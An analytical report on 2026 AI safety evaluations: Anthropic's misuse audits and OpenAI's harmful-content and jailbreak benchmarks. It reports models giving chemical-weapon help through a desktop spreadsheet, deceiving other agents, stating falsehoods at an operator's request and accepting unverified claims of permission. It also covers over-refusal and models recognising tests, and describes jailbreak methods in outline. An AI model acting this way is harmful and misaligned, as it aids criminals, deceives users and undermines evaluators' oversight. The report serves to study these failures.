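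Anthropic did not reprint the description of the pilot in the sabotage report, so readers could not tell that "elevated" meant compared with text, or that the evidence was a small study with no published rate. Anthropic also left out its explanation, which was the part most relevant to sabotage. In the report, Anthropic argues that it trained the model to have good character traits and to apply them in new situations, and that this largely worked. A setting where alignment training works less well is evidence against that claim. In summing up the exceptions to the model's good behavior, Anthropic mainly mentions over-eagerness and the aggressive pursuit of goals that users had worded strongly, and doesn't discuss the desktop misuse.

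The next day, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* attributed the finding to the "new sabotage report". Axios quoted the qualifier "in small ways" and said the problem arose in certain computer-use settings. But it left out the comparison with text, so a reader would naturally assume the new models were worse than older ones. Axios also reported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but not negligible, although that conclusion was about sabotage by the model and did not cover the crimes in the headline.

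NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* introduced a more serious error. It reported that Opus 4.6 behaved in concerning ways "when pushed to optimise its goals", and gave the help with chemical weapons as an example. Anthropic had said something similar about a separate test, in which several AI agents interacted and Opus 4.6 was told to pursue one narrow objective at all costs. There, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate and deceive the other agents. Combining the two findings makes the model seem to have been working toward a weapon to achieve its own goals, when in the pilot the auditor had drawn the weapon instructions out of it.

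The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* was more accurate. It drew on the system card and included both the comparison with text and Anthropic's explanation. It exaggerated only once, saying that the training "fails" on graphical interfaces when Anthropic had written that it was probably less effective there.

### What METR's review covered

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report for Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. The review does not give an outside opinion on misuse. METR raised many objections to Anthropic's reasoning, but none concerns the desktop misuse. Its list of clearly misaligned behavior includes over-eagerness on graphical tasks but not the spreadsheets.

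METR's review did not examine the finding, which is understandable because the report it was reviewing excluded deliberate misuse. But most people learned of the finding from that report, and METR's was its only outside review. METR saw an unredacted version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, so it was better placed than most outsiders to ask how large the pilot was.

METR's main criticism is still relevant here. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognize the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. An earlier assessment had also missed the desktop gap. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but found the gap only when it built new tests for the next model. Anthropic acknowledged that its new tools had revealed problems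 in both models that it could not detect before, but it judged that none posed a major new safety risk.

### Whether later models closed the gap

Anthropic gave the problem more prominence in its report on Sonnet 4.6. In the key findings, it wrote that many good safety traits seemed somewhat weaker on graphical interfaces, and it listed more cooperation with misuse, more over-refusal and more over-eagerness. As with Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the desktop investigations as small and published no rate.

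In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added desktop testing to its main audit, which now had about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 investigations per model. The auditor could connect the target model to a simple Linux desktop or to a real coding environment in Claude Code, and Anthropic scored bad behavior separately in each setting. Both settings have real tools but only one is graphical, so in principle the scores can help distinguish the effect of a graphical interface from the effect of having real tools.

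But the new desktop score measures the original finding only indirectly, because it covers "concerning behavior" of any kind. A model that helps a trafficker and a model that recklessly deletes a user's files could get the same score. Anthropic shows the results in a chart and doesn't say how many of the investigations used the desktop. The chart also compares models with one another, so Mythos Preview could score lower (better) than its predecessors and still behave worse on the desktop than in text.

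Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview improved on nearly all its safety measures, often by a lot. The auditors generally needed very extensive effort to draw out the most harmful behavior, which involved sexual content, fake grassroots political posts and drug synthesis. Anthropic did not mention spreadsheets or desktops in this discussion, which is weak evidence that the problem had shrunk. It also didn't say the gap had closed or describe a fix aimed at it.

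Anthropic built a dedicated test for over-eagerness on graphical tasks, using tasks that the model cannot complete in the way the user asked. The published results, which include confidence intervals, show the problem getting worse with Sonnet 4.6 and then much better with Mythos Preview. These reports contain no comparable series for misuse on the desktop.

Later results are mostly about cooperation with misuse in general. In its summary of the July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model cooperates with misuse less than any other it tested. Because that result is an overall one, the model could still have weaker refusals when operating a computer.

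How a developer closes this gap also matters, because a fix targeted at desktop use might leave the same weakness in other unfamiliar settings. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate whether its alignment scores improve because of targeted fixes or because its broader training works better. Anthropic said in its Sonnet 4.6 report that it does not train on the audit's scenarios or build training environments aimed at particular audit scores, although the results inform its broader training decisions.

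## Cooperation with misuse across Claude releases in 2026

Anthropic's broadest measure of misuse susceptibility is a score called "cooperation with human misuse". It comes from the automated behavioral audit, which Anthropic adapted for its desktop pilot. Anthropic has used the score to compare its models during 2026, but it usually shows the score as a bar in a chart, and bars from different system cards can't be combined to show a trend.

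### How the audit produces the score

For its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used about 770 scenario descriptions, each naming a topic or situation to investigate. Researchers from a range of backgrounds spent many days coming up with them. An auditor model takes one description and improvises the user, the tools and the system prompt for the model being tested. It can also rewind a conversation and try again. A filter checks for simulated users and tools that are needlessly unrealistic. The auditor is a helpful-only model, presumably because a model with normal safety training might refuse to play a criminal.

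The auditor investigated each description three times with every model in the comparison. A scoring model, also a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5, then scored each transcript on about 30 traits, including cooperation with misuse, deceiving users, refusing harmless requests and sabotage. Anthropic publishes the average score for each trait across all the investigations.

In its July 2026 report on Opus 5, Anthropic explains that the scorer rates nearly every transcript on every trait, whatever the subject, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for harmful sexual content. The misuse score is an average over many investigations in which nobody asked for anything harmful, so it would be low even for a model that often helped with harmful requests. Anthropic says the absolute values are often difficult to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

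### What an average hides

Anthropic itself warns that two models could have similar, middling averages for cooperation with misuse even if one provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the times it is asked and the other always provides detailed guidance on sabotaging a friend's birthday party.

In this invented example, the auditor runs 100 investigations on each of two models, and the scorer gives 1 for no cooperation, 2 for trivial help and 10 for grave help.

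| Invented example | Marks of 1 | Marks of 2 | Marks of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 0 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Model B | 82 | 18 | 0 | 1.18 |

Model A and Model B have the same average score, although A helped with something terrible twice and B helped with something petty 18 times. The scale is capped at 10, so a grave lapse can score at most nine points above the minimum of 1. A petty lapse that scores 2 is one point above it, so nine of them raise the average as much as one grave lapse. Few people would consider nine lapses involving birthday parties as bad as one involving chemical weapons.

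Opus 4.6 had both kinds of failure. In rare cases it gave serious help with explosives and illegal drugs, and Anthropic found that the auditor could often trick it into writing hateful posts designed to look like grassroots opinion. All of Anthropic's recent models were also occasionally willing to help undermine the rule of law, for example by drafting legally unsound government memos. Readers can't tell from a single average which of these problems produced it.

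Reading the transcripts can also reveal differences that don't appear in the scores. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic tested its audit on models it had deliberately made misaligned. The scores did not separate some of the dangerous models from ordinary ones that were merely unreliable, and human reviewers had to tell them apart.

Anthropic has tried two ways of showing severity. An appendix to the Opus 4.6 report has histograms that separate how often a behavior occurred from how bad it was. The appendices to the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reports have no such histograms. But by July, Anthropic was publishing separate scores for ten kinds of harm, including fraud, cyberattacks and several types of weapons. These scores can help identify a model that is generally cautious but weak on one dangerous subject.

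The separate scores are still averages over all investigations. On the invented scale, two cases of serious help with chemical weapons among 3,200 investigations would raise the chemical weapons score by less than 0.006 points, which is too small to see on a bar chart.

It would be better to report the share of transcripts above some level of severity. Anthropic already reports another result this way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the November report on Mythos 5.2, where the model's internal state scored 6 or more out of 10 for recognizing a test and letting that shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The same format would distinguish the two invented models, since Model A gave grave help in 2% of investigations and Model B in none.

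No format can reveal failures that the audit never triggers. The Opus 4.6 scores rest on about 100,000 queries to the model, and Anthropic says this is so much smaller than real use that the audit is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures. The number of chances to fail on any one subject is smaller still. If ten scenarios concerned chemical weapons and the auditor ran each twice, a perfect record would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14% in such scenarios, even if the runs were independent. (The ten is invented.)

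Before publishing its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked an older model, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but noted that its list of the audit's blind spots didn't mention the thin coverage of some rare, serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well.

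Anthropic had also used the audit to look more closely at weaknesses in Opus 4.6. It launched twenty auditors at once, had a model suggest twenty new directions based on what they found, and repeated this about fifty times. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled substances but occasionally complied when the auditor asked for the same thing in a different form. It was also more likely to comply with harmful requests when it did less reasoning. These findings are more useful for fixing the model than an average would be, but they don't give a failure rate because the auditors were looking for failures.

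### Which scores can be compared

Comparisons between models in the same system card are reasonably fair, because the models face the same scenario descriptions, the same auditors and the same scorer with the same instructions. The conversations still differ, because the auditor responds to what each model does. The auditor may make several more attempts after an immediate refusal, but has less reason to keep pushing if the model complies at once.

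Between cards, almost everything changes.

| System card | Scenario descriptions | Investigations per model | Auditors | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | about 770 | about 2,400 | Opus 4.5, helpful-only | Opus 4.5, helpful-only |
| Opus 5, July | about 1,600 | about 3,200 | Opus 4.8, helpful-only, and a Mythos model | Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | about 2,100 | about 4,100 | Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version | Mythos 5 |

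New scenarios can change a score even if the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose that a model averages 3 in scenarios involving misuse and 1 in all the others. If misuse scenarios make up 30% of the total, its overall score is 1.6. If Anthropic then adds many scenarios on other subjects, so that misuse makes up only 15%, the score falls to 1.3. The model would seem to have improved by half of its distance from the minimum without any change in how it responds to criminals. (These figures are also invented.)

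Other changes could raise the scores. A more capable auditor may be better at persuading a model to cooperate with misuse, and a more capable scorer may detect harmful help that an older one missed. Anthropic also updates the grading criteria for each generation of models to reflect its current view of the risks. Outsiders cannot work out the net effect of these changes, so a lower score in September than in February is not evidence of progress.

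The rankings are easier to compare across audits because Anthropic runs older models through each new one. In July, Anthropic ranked Opus 5 ahead of both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 on overall misaligned behavior, which includes cooperation with misuse. Opus 5 still ranked ahead of both in September, when the audit had about 500 more scenarios. The July ranking evidently didn't depend on the set of scenarios, but it may depend on the scorer, which was the same both times.

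The scorer, Mythos 5, was also one of the models being compared. It might have favored its own transcripts, but it ranked itself behind Opus 5. Anthropic also tests whether models grade bad behavior more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, and the effect was only 0.1 points out of 10. Mythos 5 therefore had no clear bias on this test. Leniency toward all Claude models would also largely cancel out, because every model in the chart is a Claude.

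The audits have also become more precise. Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one, because results from the same scenario tend to be similar. If two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the February audit was equivalent to about 1,150 independent investigations and the July audit to about 2,100. On that assumption, the July audit provided about 85% more information with roughly 40% more investigations.

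### Results from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2

In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was comparable to Opus 4.5 on most core safety measures in the audit. Anthropic gave the misuse scores only in a chart, with 95% confidence intervals.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted users. Later audits compared Mythos 5 with its successors. In July, it cooperated with misuse more than Opus 5 did, and in September, its overall behavior was worse than that of both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

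Sonnet 5 is a smaller model that Anthropic describes as more resistant to misuse than Sonnet 4.6. It still fell short of the more capable recent Opus and Mythos models on overall alignment. When tested in Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, so some of its improvement on that test may be general caution.

Opus 5, released on July 24, cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. It also refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, so over-refusal doesn't explain its lead over them. It refused slightly more harmless requests than Mythos 5, so caution could explain a little of its advantage over that model. On harmful sexual content, it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 but within the margin of error of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

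The September 1 result for Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5's. Anthropic describes the newer model as cooperating with misuse "somewhat more readily" in the executive summary, "more readily" in the key findings, and "slightly more" in the audit chapter. These descriptions suggest different sizes of change, and because the scores aren't printed, readers have to estimate the difference from a chart.

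The refusal test results for Mythos 5.1 matched those of the audit. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at a comparable rate. For Opus 5, the audit had shown a clear improvement over Opus 4.8, but the refusal tests had shown little change.

The results conflict most for Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 22, 2026) reports that the model got the best audit scores of any model to date. The system card, published the same day, reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model evaluated. The agent tests covered Claude Code and computer use, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

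Both results can be true because the audit covers dozens of traits. Anthropic's announcement highlights that Opus 5.5 is less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the limits it has been given. These improvements concern harm that the model starts itself, and large gains there could outweigh a decline in refusals. Opus 5.5 also helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, so it may be more willing to do all kinds of security work.

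Opus 5.5 also had mixed results on ordinary questions. Anthropic found that it gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful messages than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores, but those scores alone do not show these regressions.

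Anthropic also changed the audit again for Opus 5.5, broadening its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Three weeks earlier, the Mythos 5.1 report had listed very long interactions and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. Longer tasks could reveal more misuse, since it may take many turns to persuade a model to cooperate. The report also listed language as a blind spot, because most investigations are in English and the scores therefore give little weight to greater susceptibility in other languages.

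Anthropic announced its latest release, a pair, on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As before, the two are a single model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The increase in evaluation awareness that cheema reports makes a low misuse score for this model harder to interpret.

### False histories, operator instructions and claims of permission

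The audit has separate scores for some situations in which a model might be more likely to cooperate with misuse. In one, the auditor inserts harmful replies into the conversation as though the target model had already written them. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies might then write more harmful replies.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 resisted false histories slightly better than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 5 was slightly worse at this than Sonnet 4.6, although it resisted misuse better overall. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The score for Mythos 5.1 may overstate the danger to the public, because in some investigations the auditor also wrote part of the model's private reasoning, an option Anthropic does not give commercial customers.

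Another score covers harmful instructions from an operator, the business or developer that writes the system prompt. This differs from ordinary misuse because the user may be the victim. For example, an operator could tell the model to deceive the operator's customers, which the audit scores separately. Anthropic reports a minor regression for Sonnet 5 on harmful operator instructions.

Mythos 5.1 also became more compliant with operators on an honesty test, which checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. It was less honest on this test than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts that asked for false statements, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model identified the claims as false in its reasoning but made them anyway, partly because it judged them to be low-harm.

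The more serious change in Mythos 5.1 involved claims of permission. The audit measures whether a model treats an unverifiable claim of authority as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Opus 5 and about as much as Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls worrying. This weakness is difficult to remove without causing over-refusal, because many legitimate professionals can't prove who they are in a chat window, and a model that ignored every such claim would be much less useful to them.

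### When extra safeguards make the score worse

Most of these scores describe the model alone, without the filters (classifiers) that Anthropic adds to its products. A classifier can end the conversation or pass the request to a less capable model. To test the whole system, Anthropic ran about 1,000 investigations on Opus 5 with the classifiers on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

The full system scored slightly worse on several measures than Opus 5 alone. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 took over and sometimes answered where Opus 5 would have refused. On forbidden cyberattacks, the full system did worse than Opus 5 alone but better than previously released models.

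Anthropic argues that the full system is nevertheless safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and can't help as much. This is reasonable, but the audit can't confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that at such low scores, the measures mostly reflect how willing a model is to help rather than how useful its help would be. A weak answer from Opus 4.8 might get the same score as a much more dangerous one from Opus 5.

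Fable 5.1 had the same problem in September. Its classifiers send blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology and AI research requests to Opus 5. In the audit without safeguards, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. The decline therefore probably came from the cybersecurity fallback to the older Opus 4.8, not from the biology fallback.

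## OpenAI's harmful-content tests from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it would soon stop publishing results from its saturated question test and instead report the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of multilingual conversations. Anthropic kept running its own saturated question test to detect large regressions.

The harder set showed differences between models that the old one could not. GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for help with violent and nonviolent crime. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on one category of sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers read the sexual replies and judged the violations to be low in severity.

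### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's switch to safe completions with GPT-5 also changed what its tests measure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how the older training, which taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, can fail. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered a question about igniting pyrotechnics, then refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious wording.

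The new method judges the answer instead of the request. During training, one grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

As an example with invented scores, suppose a detailed, dangerous answer gets *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is zero. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general answer. If it can't safely give even a partial answer, it can still earn some reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting a harmless alternative.

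Under this formula, an answer with *h* = 1 and a minor violation, *s* = 0.7, would earn more than the perfectly safe one above. This could push a model toward frequent small violations and away from rare large ones, and there is some sign of this in the results. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method. The safe-completion model did better on ambiguous requests but slightly worse on openly malicious ones. They think its additional failures were probably less severe.

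OpenAI also compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole gain. On a separate set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

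OpenAI asked human reviewers to check the general result without showing them its safety policy. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

OpenAI's published score, "not_unsafe", does not reflect how severe violations are, so a model whose violations become much milder gets no credit unless some of them disappear. OpenAI also changed its policy, which used to prohibit advice or instructions for wrongdoing in general and now prohibits answers that would make the harm materially easier to carry out. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, so a model that had always given such overviews would score better under the new policy without changing.

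### GPT-5.5 Instant: two significant falls

Instant models are the fast versions that ChatGPT uses for everyday conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 4, 2026) compares the new model with three older ones on the Production Benchmarks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the direct predecessor, as there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

| Category (share of replies that broke no rule) | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant | Change from 5.3 to 5.5 |
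|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.009 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 | +0.030 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | −0.057 |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | −0.077 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.006 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | −0.164* |
| Sexual | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | −0.051* |
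| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | −0.035 |

Both significant changes are for the worse. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model regressed, but it points to system-level safeguards that the test leaves out. A separate layer is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and users OpenAI believes are under 18 get further protection from sexual content and gore. OpenAI doesn't mention any extra safeguard to protect adults from gore.

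The gore category covers graphic or gratuitous descriptions. Help with violence is counted separately, under violent illicit behavior, and that score rose slightly. The two falls are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 Instant would help a criminal. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of a later card, the blogger thezvi does not object to gore that a user wants but treats poor results as a possible warning that something else has gone wrong. That worry is reasonable, but the two scores for illicit behavior did not show a similar decline here.

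Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a slow decline. The score for sexual content involving minors fell at every release in the table, from 0.924 to 0.810, but the last drop was too small to be marked with an asterisk. For sexual content in general, OpenAI had already reported a regression in the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, which did worse than the two models before it. GPT-5.5 Instant then did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant.

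### The exact paired McNemar test

OpenAI decides which changes are significant with an exact paired McNemar test. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test ignores every prompt that both passed or both failed. Let *b* be the number that only the new model failed and *c* the number that only the old one failed. If the models were equally safe, each of these *b* + *c* prompts would be as likely to count against one model as the other, like a series of fair coin tosses. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

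*p* = 2 × P(at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* tosses)

(When *b* = *c*, *p* is simply 1.)

Suppose the new model alone failed on 20 prompts and the old model alone failed on 8. The chance of at most 8 heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.8%, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.036, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. If these counts came from a set of 200 prompts and both models failed another 20, the old model would score 0.86 and the new one 0.80. A test that treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts would give a *p* of about 0.11, and the drop could be mistaken for chance.

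Even a small change can have a small *p*-value, though. With the same 20 and 8 in a set of 2,000 prompts, the score would fall by only 0.6 points, but *p* would still be 0.036.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but it can be inferred from some of the scores. The smallest number of prompts that fits all four gore scores, after rounding, is 128. If there were 128, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 17 and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 38. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many prompts both models failed. But even if there were none, which is the least favorable case for finding a difference, *p* for the difference between the two models would be below 0.01.

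The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant passed them all and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, so *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *p* = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The fall from a perfect score to 0.943 could easily be chance. The difference would have been significant only if GPT-5.5 Instant had failed at least six prompts, which in a set this small is a fall of 11 points. "Not statistically significant" can therefore mean that the category has too few prompts to detect even a fairly large regression.

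Because there are eight categories, the probability of at least one false alarm at a 5% significance threshold could be as high as about one in three, even if nothing had changed. The gore result is too strong for chance to be a likely explanation. The fall in sexual content was much smaller, so a second measurement would be more useful there.

### Merged categories and new scores for old models

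The May card merged two earlier categories, hate and harassment, because they overlapped. A merged score can hide opposite changes in the two. If hate fell from 0.95 to 0.85 while harassment rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and each had the same number of prompts, the merged score would stay at 0.875. The GPT-5 card used even narrower categories, including threatening hate speech, on which the fast model had regressed. OpenAI no longer reports that category separately, so readers can't track the weakness into 2026.

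OpenAI also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. A reader tracing the old violence score might compare it with "violent illicit behavior", which measures something else, and miss the largest fall in the table, from "violence" to "gore".

A model's score in a category can differ between cards even when the category's content stays the same. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 0.853 for nonviolent illicit behavior. By May 2026, the score was 0.907. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model for its comparisons and also revises its policies, graders and prompts, so any of these changes could have contributed to the rise.

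An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), provides the second measurement. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant again, three months after the May card:

| Category | 5.3 to 5.5 Instant, May card | 5.3 to 5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 to 0.703 | 0.812 to 0.604 |
| Sexual | 0.857 to 0.806 | 0.888 to 0.836 |
| Hate | 0.904 to 0.827 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Extremism | 1.000 to 0.943 | 0.943 to 0.925 |

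The individual scores moved by up to 17 points, but both significant falls reappeared. The gap for sexual content was almost identical (5.1 and 5.2 points), and the gap for gore grew from 16 points to 21. The fall in hate, which OpenAI hadn't marked as significant, disappeared. Differences between scores within a card seem far more reliable than the individual scores, and OpenAI also advises readers to compare scores within a card.

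By then OpenAI had largely repaired both regressions. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant later in May raised its gore score from 0.604 to 0.797 and its sexual-content score from 0.836 to 0.989, as measured in August. A second update in June scored 0.827 for gore and 0.970 for sexual content. The improvement only partly carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users and scored 0.765 and 0.914. OpenAI says these are the two categories in which GPT-5.6 Sol was not comparable to the June version.

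### Why a score on hard prompts is not a failure rate

GPT-5.5 Instant broke the gore policy on about 30% of the test prompts in May. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model produces forbidden gore in all conversations, or even in conversations about violence. OpenAI warns in each card that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

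The rate in ordinary use depends on how common such cases are. If a share *π* of conversations are as hard as the test, and the model fails on a fraction *f* of them and a fraction *g* of all the others, its overall failure rate is

*πf* + (1 − *π*)*g*

If a model fails in 30% of hard conversations (*f* = 30%), one conversation in 10,000 is hard, and the model never fails in the rest, its overall failure rate would be 0.003%, or three in 100,000. The test measures only *f*, and the one-in-10,000 figure is invented for this example.

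OpenAI directly estimated the overall rate of disallowed content for the July release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a "deployment simulation" that starts from a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Sol wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and an automated grader checked the replies for disallowed content.

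The grader found disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of Sol's simulated replies. On the hard sexual prompts, Sol failed 5.2% of the time, more than 70 times as often. The two methods also showed opposite changes from GPT-5.5. Sol did slightly better on the hard prompts (0.948 against 0.944), but its violation rate in the simulation was 40% higher, up from 0.05%. A model can improve on a set of known difficult prompts and still produce violations more often in the far larger number of conversations outside that set.

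The increase in the simulation is uncertain. OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold for significance and did not correct for testing several categories. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, only slightly smaller than the increase. The simulation also replaces only the last reply, so it can't show how a whole conversation with the new model would have gone.

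The hard prompts are still useful because they gather rare cases into a set of a hundred or so. Studying a weakness that appears in a few conversations per 100,000 would otherwise require a very large random sample. On the hard gore prompts, for example, Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585, all well below the 0.800 of GPT-5.5's reasoning model.

### Jailbreaks: from 99% to 6% and back

OpenAI's jailbreak tests went through the same cycle. For GPT-5, OpenAI used StrongReject, which inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. GPT-5's reasoning model gave an acceptable reply at least 99.5% of the time in every category, and o3 did so at least 98.5% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement.

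OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, uses a much harder fixed set of prompts. They were written by attacker models, including OpenAI's GPT-Red, that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The figures below are the share of attacks each model resisted without the filters OpenAI uses in its products. The smaller GPT-6 Sol followed later in September.

| Attack category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
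|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

The prompt selection exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against a random 10% of attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that succeeded against the first model, that model will score 0% on that set and the second will score 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores were to be expected for the earlier models because the attackers had targeted them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of severe biology attacks but responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in OpenAI's regular refusal test.

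Astra might also have learned to recognize the style of the attackers used in its training. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to make training data. The overall scores limit how much familiarity could have helped. In high-risk biology, 2.7% of the attacks succeeded. Even if all of those came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra still resisted about 94.6% of that attacker's prompts. In cybersecurity, the resistance rate in the same worst case is 83%. Most of the robustness evidently extends to at least one new attacker, although that attacker's prompts were also written to beat older models.

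OpenAI also uses multi-turn attackers, because a fixed set of prompts can't show how a model handles an attacker who adapts. These attackers probe the model, read its answers and change their approach. They are based on OpenAI's internal red-teaming, in which staff try to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI charts the worst-case success rate for each attack budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

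Results on this measure depend on the grader's accuracy as well as the model's safety. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, with each error independent of the others, a model that gave 100 safe replies would still fail 63% of the time. For this reason, OpenAI expects results to vary more at high budgets. When GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on the test in May, OpenAI called the result "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking, and Astra improved on both. This test provides better evidence of Astra's general robustness than the fixed set does, because OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training and they differ considerably from the ones it did use.

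### Agents and over-refusal in the GPT-6 tests

The GPT-6 Astra card also adds misuse tests for agents, again drawn from difficult real conversations. In July, the agent tests in OpenAI's section on model safety had mostly covered accidents, such as overwriting a user's files. In the new tests, a user may want help with fraud or planning a violent attack. The grader judges the model's actions as well as its final message, so OpenAI replaced "not_unsafe" with a "safe completion rate" that covers both. OpenAI reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing harmful tasks and avoiding harmful actions.

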